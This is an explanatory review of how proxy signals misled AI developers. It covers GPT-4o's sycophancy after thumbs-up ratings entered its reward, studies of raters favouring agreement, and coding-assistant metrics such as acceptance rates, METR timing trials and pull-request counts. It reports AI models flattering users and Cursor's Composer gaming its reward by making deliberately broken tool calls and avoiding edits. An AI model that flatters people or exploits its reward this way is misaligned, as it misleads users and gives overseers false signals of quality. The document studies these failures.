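The offline results were generally good. The best candidate in the A/B tests was a version that staff called HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

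The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone was less impressed with HH, which it thought did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that some testers felt the model was slightly off but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts agree that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the model because users in the A/B tests had liked it.

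Those A/B tests were unlikely to reveal the problem, because OpenAI judged the model partly by its thumbs ratings and had just trained it to earn better ones. Meta's test of its Reels survey had the same weakness. OpenAI's tests also tracked usage, but that gave the same result as the ratings.

The complaints after the release don't prove that the A/B tests were wrong about what most users liked. People who complain online aren't a random sample of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, and OpenAI has published no survey of the rest. The company's main standard was its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI decided that HH failed that standard, whether or not the average user enjoyed it.

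### How a change of weight can reverse a ranking

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An example with invented scores shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes a candid reply and a flattering one.

| Reward signal | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
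| Main signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| User approval | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If approval carries a share w of the total weight and the main signal carries the rest, the combined scores are:

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering reply wins when 0.7w is greater than 0.3, which means when approval has more than about 43 per cent of the weight.

| Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
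|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 | Candid |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.66 | Candid |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 | Flattering |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.74 | Flattering |

At 40 per cent, the flattering reply scores almost as high as the candid one, but training still makes candid replies more likely. At 50 per cent, the scores have changed by only a few hundredths, but training now makes flattering replies more likely.

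The flattering reply can start to win even if the developer doesn't increase the weight on approval. It wins once approval has more than three-quarters of the main signal's weight. With 60 points on the main signal and 40 on approval, the candid reply wins by 68 to 66. If another change cuts the main signal to 50 points and leaves approval at 40, the flattering reply wins by 61 to 60.

The tipping point also varies by question. Users asking for help with a sum probably prefer the right answer, so both signals reward the same reply whatever their weights. A model could therefore become much more flattering about people's plans and still do well on tests of maths and coding.

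### Was the thumbs signal responsible?

The example shows only that user approval could have caused the shift. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each of the combined changes may have played a part. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal conclusion that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither source gives the weights.

Engineers normally settle such questions with an ablation, which means retraining the model with one ingredient left out. Nobody has published one that isolates the thumbs signal, and a single ablation might mislead anyway. Suppose candid replies start 0.3 ahead of flattering ones, and two separate changes each reduce that lead by 0.2. Either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.1, but together they put the flattering reply ahead by 0.1. Removing either change would fix the problem, so an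 engineer who removed only one might conclude that it was the cause. To find out how the two interact, OpenAI would have to compare four versions of the model: one with both changes, one with neither, and one with each change alone.

It isn't clear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described them as something it already used to teach its models, but in its second account it described them as an additional signal introduced in the April update. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the second account, was surprised that the ratings seemed to be influencing the model in this way for the first time, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had used the ratings less directly before.

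A further reason for doubt is that the version OpenAI restored, GG, was reportedly sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG, released in late March, was one of them. They report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. Company leaders had also begun receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A signal first added in April can't have caused sycophancy in March, so either earlier updates had also rewarded users' approval, or something else was making the model sycophantic too.

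ChatGPT's memory may have contributed to the sycophancy. ChatGPT can use stored information about a user when it writes a reply, and OpenAI had seen cases where this made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research by a team at Meta makes an effect from memory more plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement with a user's claim. The rate of such agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points when a profile of the user came directly before the message. It also rose when the models first read a conversation with a different person, so knowing about the user can't be the only reason. A long analytical text with nothing personal in it slightly reduced the rate. These increases required no change in training, but the experiment did not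 test ChatGPT's memory feature.

AI judges may also make models sycophantic, because grading criteria such as empathy or supportiveness can reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using judges whose criteria emphasised such values. After 1,000 training steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the criteria played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, whereas randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

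User approval probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy in April, since OpenAI, in its published account, and its employees have both suggested that it did. How much it contributed is unknown.

### How strongly do raters favour agreement?

Researchers had suspected for years that human ratings reward agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of replies in which people had chosen the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices.

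Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply would be chosen, but no single feature raised a reply's chance from 50 per cent to more than about 56. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, and it conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues also tested that conflict directly, using 266 common misconceptions and the preference model (another name for a reward model) behind Anthropic's Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer corrections with explanations, though less reliably as the misconceptions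 became harder.

These human raters had to judge which reply was right without internet access. They were outsiders who did not hold the misconceptions, so the experiment measured how easily a good argument for a false claim could fool them. A ChatGPT user may also give a thumbs-up partly because they enjoy a reply that compliments them.

Optimising for the preference model had mixed effects. When the preference model chose the best of up to 32 replies, two of the three kinds of sycophancy the researchers measured became less common. Some kinds increased during reinforcement learning, but the language model was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

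Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied the question again using three datasets of human choices, including one that Sharma and colleagues had used. They compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The last two columns give the difference in percentage points, first for all claims and then for invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

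| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable (%) | Less agreeable (%) | Difference, all claims | Difference, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5 | 24.9 | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open site | 28.4 | 19.8 | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the remaining pairs, the two replies were equally agreeable. The overall preference for agreeable replies is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the claim deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer flattery.

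Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to a thumbs rating, because its voters are ordinary users rather than people doing an annotation task. When its users made invalid moral claims, they favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. They also favoured agreement more when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8). These results suggest that approval is least reliable when users most need someone to disagree with them, although the two replies usually came from different models and may have differed in other ways that voters cared about.

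*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which appeared the month after the rollback, describes a similar signal in another deployed chatbot. The paper's reward model predicts how often users will give a reply a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate, which shows only that the model can predict the proxy. The paper cautions that the signal mainly captures positive tone, and recommends using it together with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

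### Do people prefer advice that harms their judgement?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both what people thought of sycophantic advice and how it affected them, because preferring a flattering reply is harmless if the flattery has no further effect.

The researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models still affirmed the writer's actions 51 per cent of the time on average.

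Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that researchers had set to either affirm or disapprove of their actions. The affirming chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

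| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | +43% to +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −21% to −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | up to +15% | +9% |

People in the live chats were also 13 per cent more inclined to use the sycophantic version again. In an exploratory analysis of messages to the other person, 75 per cent of participants who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirming advice.

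In the imagined conflicts, approval misranked the advice, favouring replies that made people less willing to put things right when outsiders agreed that they were at fault. The real conflicts are less clear, because nobody knew who was at fault and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, because readers tended to interpret "neutral" replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot leaves people worse off than having no chatbot.

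*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group with no chatbot, and its results are more reassuring. The 1,500 participants first said which way they were leaning on economic decisions, such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market. They then decided alone, after talking to a standard chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The standard chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. Yet people with opposite leanings who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone, and they were more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3 per cent expected people to move further apart. Biased advice can still contain useful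 facts, and users may allow for the bias.

People also found the more sycophantic version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were somewhat less willing to use it again, though this last result was only marginally significant.

The two studies can both be right. Cheng and colleagues compared an ordinary level of sycophancy with outright disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with a much higher level. Approval may rise with agreement up to roughly the level of today's chatbots and then fall. HH doesn't fit this pattern easily because it was more sycophantic than its predecessor and still won its A/B tests. It may have won for other reasons, such as better answers, or because people also ask ChatGPT about their own lives, where praise may be more welcome than in a question about dividing money.

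Average effects can hide harm to a few people, as happened with the simulated users who rewarded bad advice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. These cases don't show how common such crises are or how often the chatbot caused them. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. That is enough people to need a safety team's careful attention, but their ratings would barely change the average in an A/B test.

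### What changed after the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavioural faults, such as unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good, the opposite of what it had decided with HH. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce the known limitations of even small updates.

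GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less sycophantic by OpenAI's own measurements. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent for GPT-4o to under 6 per cent for GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, it fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, gives both sets of figures. Outside testers also found GPT-5 safer in conversations about mental health, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

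It is less clear whether the industry as a whole has improved. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no increase in sycophancy over time. But Gubailovsky's report for the Russian magazine TechInsider, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study in which newer models had almost stopped inventing references but had become more likely to agree with users. The studies may disagree because one measures arguments in favour of a user's plan and the other measures agreement with false statements.

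Sycophancy also varies by topic, which overall averages don't show. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026), quoted in Willison's *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. The rate was 25 per cent for conversations about relationships and 38 per cent for those about spirituality. Users and raters can seldom check the answers on those subjects.

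### The users who missed GPT-4o

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some unhappy users found the new model colder, and some felt that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Also in October, Altman said that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Customers can now choose among several personalities.

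The reaction complicates OpenAI's first proposed remedy. In April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people tired of flattery, as Bing's users eventually tired of bad search results. But users who grieve for a model after months of daily conversation are satisfied in the long term, and they would have said so in a survey. Judged by the preferences they ended up with, GPT-4o was the better product. They might have judged it differently by the preferences they had before they started using it, but nobody recorded those.

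Frequent use is just as ambiguous. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company looks at whether users return, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but a high return rate doesn't show that users are doing well. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

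The users who objected may also have had a good point, because a friendly manner is a real benefit to someone who wants company, and a candid answer can still be friendly. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone and content separately. Affirming people's actions made them less willing to repair the conflict, but whether the advice sounded warm or machine-like made no significant difference. A company could therefore keep the warmth and drop the undeserved agreement. A thumbs-up doesn't show which of the two a user liked, but an A/B test could if it compared a warm model that agrees too readily with an equally warm one that doesn't.

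## Did accepted code and a feeling of speed mean that programmers got more done?

When a programmer accepts an AI coding assistant's suggestion, the company that makes the assistant gets a signal much like a thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply. But code is easier to check than relationship advice, because researchers can time the work, see whether the code is kept, and count the programs that reach users. They have used such measures to check three proxies.

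| Proxy | What it stands for | How companies use it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of suggestions accepted | Help to the programmer | To train models and choose between versions |
| Perceived speedup | Time saved | To judge in surveys how much AI helps |
| Volume of coding activity | Finished, useful software | As a target for programmers |

A model can learn to exploit a metric if a company trains it on that metric. A manager who only tracks the metric doesn't change the model, so any pressure to improve the metric is on the programmers.

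### What was an accepted suggestion worth?

GitHub Copilot, an assistant launched in 2022, suggests code as a programmer types. Its acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, emailed a survey to 17,420 users and matched 2,047 responses to the respondents' Copilot usage records. On average, users accepted 27 per cent of suggestions.

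Of the usage measures, acceptance rate best predicted how productive people said they felt, but the correlation was only 0.24, so it accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation. Ziegler and colleagues, who worked at GitHub, also recorded whether accepted code was still there after intervals ranging from 30 seconds to ten minutes. These measures predicted perceived productivity less well, which is surprising because accepting code and then deleting it presumably wastes a programmer's time.

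One explanation is that acceptance is the better measure of help. Another is that a good suggestion makes people feel productive when it appears, whatever happens to the code later. The study can't distinguish the two because its reference measure was how productive people said they felt. Ziegler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 25 people in which survey answers did not correlate significantly with the time people took to finish their tasks.

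GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. In GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company explains that it later realised this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. An invented comparison of two models shows why:

| | Finishes lines | Writes whole blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 100 |
| Suggestions accepted | 40 | 25 |
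| Characters per suggestion | 10 | 120 |
| Share of accepted characters kept | 95% | 60% |
| Characters accepted and kept | 380 | 1,800 |

The first model has the higher acceptance rate, but most of what it writes would have taken the programmer a second or two to type. GitHub therefore also began to optimise for accepted and retained characters, "code flow" and other metrics. It reports that a newer model raised retained characters by 20 per cent and the acceptance rate by 12 per cent.

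Counting characters has the opposite weakness, since it favours long-winded code. When GitHub trained the newer model by reinforcement learning, an early version produced overly long completions with too many comments, and the company had to add penalties for unnecessary ones. GitHub doesn't say which part of the reward caused this.

GitHub's account is good evidence that its engineers came to distrust the acceptance rate. It is weaker evidence that programmers were harmed, because GitHub gives no figures for how much worse off they were with the models that scored well on this metric.

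### Training on every accept and reject

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, went further and trained its autocomplete model, Tab, directly on users' decisions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, its average reward is

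0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only if p, its chance of being accepted, is above 25 per cent. The average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.15 if that chance is 40 per cent and -0.15 if it is 10 per cent. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size, which should reduce the bias towards short suggestions.

The model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. If users had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 25 and reject about 54 instead of 75.

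GitHub's figures for another Copilot feature, which predicts a programmer's next edit, show a similar pattern. The first two columns of numbers come from GitHub's A/B tests of each release against the version then in use. Multiplying them gives the last column.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
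| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In November the acceptance rate rose by more than a quarter, while programmers accepted slightly fewer suggestions. That may well have been an improvement, since some had complained that the feature was too eager, though others had asked for it to be more assertive. But a company could raise its acceptance rate by withholding every suggestion it was unsure of, including many useful ones. JetBrains (2025), which makes a rival editor, guards against this by trying to raise the acceptance rate without lowering the share of code that its completion feature writes. It also tracks how often programmers cancel, edit or delete suggestions.

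A large AI model graded this feature's suggestions during training. GitHub optimised for the acceptance rate only when choosing which finished version to launch, whereas Cursor also optimised for it during training.

### Two exploits in live training

Cursor has since applied its method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. Jackson and colleagues report two exploits.

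Cursor initially discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, made an invalid tool call (an instruction to read a file or run a command, for example). Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples brought no penalty. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model has a 20 per cent chance of success. A genuine attempt then scores −0.6 on average, which is worse than not being scored. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

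The other exploit was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Such questions are often appropriate, but the reward never pushed the model back towards editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

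Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done. They write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but it is doubtful whether the reward does capture what users want. Cursor noticed the fall in edits by monitoring a separate statistic, so users' responses had not corrected the problem on their own.

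Cursor's A/B tests showed modest gains. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 per cent less often, and the agent responded faster. The first two measures closely resemble the feedback that Cursor trains on, which was also a weakness of OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o. Users also respond within about an hour, while a bug in the code may take months to appear.

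### How much time did programmers think they had saved?

Timing programmers' work is a better way to check whether a tool saves time than asking for their impressions. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The trial recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the study.

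The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours on average. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each one. Because the tasks were set in advance, nobody could look more productive by writing longer code or splitting a job into several. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The table applies the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

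| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

Developers believed that AI had saved them 20 minutes when it had added 19. The confidence interval for the measured time runs from 102 to 139 minutes. Perceived speed therefore ranked working with AI above working without it, the reverse of the ranking by measured time.

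The times came from the developers' own records of how long each task took, so those records differed from their overall impression. The error therefore probably arose when they compared the two conditions from memory. The developers did not have to use AI on tasks where it was allowed, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it.

The trial doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general, even at the time. Its sixteen participants were an unusual group, experts working on mature projects with high standards, and only 44 per cent had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which everyone did the same self-contained exercise and AI made programmers 21 to 56 per cent faster. Programmers may also want more from a tool than saved time. One participant in a later METR trial compared coding without AI to walking across a city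 after getting used to taking an Uber, and programmers may reasonably accept slower work if it is less tiring.

### The slowdown is out of date

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial no longer reliably measures the effect of AI, mainly because many developers refused to work without AI.

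The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the original study. For those ten, METR estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent, with an interval from a 38 per cent saving to a 9 per cent slowdown. For the 47 new developers, the estimated saving was 4 per cent, with an interval from a 15 per cent saving to a 9 per cent slowdown. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on speed in either group.

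The true savings were probably larger than the trial measured. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI, and AI would save 5 minutes on each of six tasks and 60 minutes on each of the other four. The average saving is 27 per cent, but if the developer submitted only the first six, the trial would measure a saving of 5 per cent.

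METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while an agent was running.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how much these missing tasks matter. AI saved developers 6 per cent of their time across all the available data, and 12 per cent on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour. The estimated saving rises to roughly 20 per cent if half of all tasks and developers were missing and AI would have helped them about as much as in the most favourable cases in the data. TFD chose these assumptions to lean towards a large effect, but nobody can correct properly for tasks that never entered the trial. The true figure could be higher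 if the developers who stayed away were getting much more out of AI than anyone who took part.

### Working faster on things that matter less

Programmers now report much larger gains. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more *value* their work had, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times.

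These answers can differ even if both are accurate, because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of ten. That is a tenfold speedup, but the researcher has not gained nine hours if the dashboard is only slightly useful and they would never have spent ten hours on it.

Both figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could see the public results of two of them and was confident that both claims were overstated. The sample was far from random, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded.

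METR's newest trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, did not rely on self-reports or let participants choose their tasks. Participants had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This was a pilot on a single task. It had no group without AI, so it measures the newer model's benefit over the older one rather than the total benefit of using either.

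METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a different outcome, how quickly the company's models were improving. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives METR's main estimate as roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. So Anthropic's researchers are probably benefiting from AI, but a company's rate of progress depends on much more than how long each programmer takes over a task.

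### A company that doubled its pull requests

Most research on coding assistants measures activity or time. Of the 14 productivity studies in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), nine measured how long people took to complete a task, four counted commits (sets of changes that a programmer saves to a project) and one counted lines of code. Programmers usually group commits into a pull request, which colleagues review before merging it into the main version of the code.

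In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement.

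He and colleagues estimated how much of this increase came from AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change for coworkers whose use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent at first and continued to rise with use, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once. AI may have caused some of that too, for example through automated reviewers, so in total it raised output to somewhere between about 1.5 and 2.09 times its earlier level. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when and how much to use AI, and other statistical methods gave smaller estimates.

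The developers don't seem to have responded to the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the growth wasn't concentrated in routine maintenance. Bug fixes increased faster than pull requests in general, which could mean that developers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones.

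The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, known as reverts, fell slightly. That is reassuring, but someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and people were examining less of the code. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share with no human review therefore rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, so the number with no human review grew about ninefold. The company's chosen metric did not reflect this increase. Automated reviewers covered 84 per cent of pull requests by April 2026, and they may catch many of the faults that people would have caught.

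Other data raise more concern about quality. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites figures on 22,000 developers from Faros, a company that collects data on programmers' work. The developers' individual gains had persisted, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than the gains. These are a vendor's figures, and the trend could partly reflect teams taking on riskier projects.

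The cost of the extra output was also rising. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 for each developer who submitted pull requests. The April figure works out to about $19 per pull request, still little compared with a programmer's salary.

### From lines of code to software that people use

None of He and colleagues' measures shows whether the additional code was worth writing. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closer by following output through to releases, the packaged versions that developers publish for others to use. It compares each of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

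The table shows developers' output after they adopted autocomplete, agents they supervise and agents that work alone, with output before adoption set at 1.

| Stage of production | Output after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch had not. A growing share of them did not attract even a small audience. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them.

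The most likely explanation for the shortfall is that AI speeds up some stages of work more than others. Suppose a team can write ten changes a week and review twelve. If AI lets it write twenty, it can finish only twelve, so its finished work rises by 20 per cent even though its coding activity has risen by 100 per cent.

In this example, extra code can't replace any review at all. Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model in which it can do so to a limited extent. If output at one stage grows by a factor A while human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

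[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one, and σ measures how easily output from the previous stage can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With an illustrative θ of 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21 per cent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 per cent. An unlimited supply would also raise output by about 26 per cent, because (1 − 0.5)^(−1/3) is 1.26. After a tenfold increase, better code-writing tools would therefore add almost nothing until people could also review, plan and release software faster.

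Other evidence points to the same bottleneck. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that gains in coding did not fully carry through to software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. At He and colleagues' company, pull requests marked as written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging.

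### How a slowdown and a doubling can both be right

Some of the disagreement between the studies comes from when they were done. METR's developers were slower with the tools of early 2025. The doubling of pull requests happened mostly after more capable agents arrived, and METR's later trial suggests that the tools saved time.

The age of the code also matters. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. METR's first trial used mature projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code, where one would expect AI to help least.

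Time per task also differs from output per month. A programmer who gives three tasks to three agents may wait longer for each task than if they had done it themselves, and still finish more in a week. They would look slow if we added up the hours for each task, but fast if we counted pull requests.

Even for the same tool and period, the size of the gain depends on what researchers measure, so accurate figures can be chosen to praise or dismiss the tool. In data from Demirer and colleagues, autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 per cent, commits by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent. They also report that field experiments by Cui and others found a gain of roughly 26 per cent from autocomplete.

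The researchers observed a shortfall between commits and releases, but limits on human review could have produced it even if the models had not learned to exploit a reward. Cursor's two exploits are direct evidence of such learning, but Cursor has not published how much time or working software its users lost because of them. To connect reward exploitation to the shortfall, a company would have to randomly assign programmers to models trained on different rewards, then track how much of the accepted code people ended up using.

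## How long did the gaps go unnoticed, and why?

Detection lag is the time between deploying a system and recognizing that its proxy has diverged from the real goal. Hospitals used a health score for years before researchers published that it passed over sicker patients. Cursor can update its coding agent every five hours, so it can correct a faulty reward on the day it notices one.

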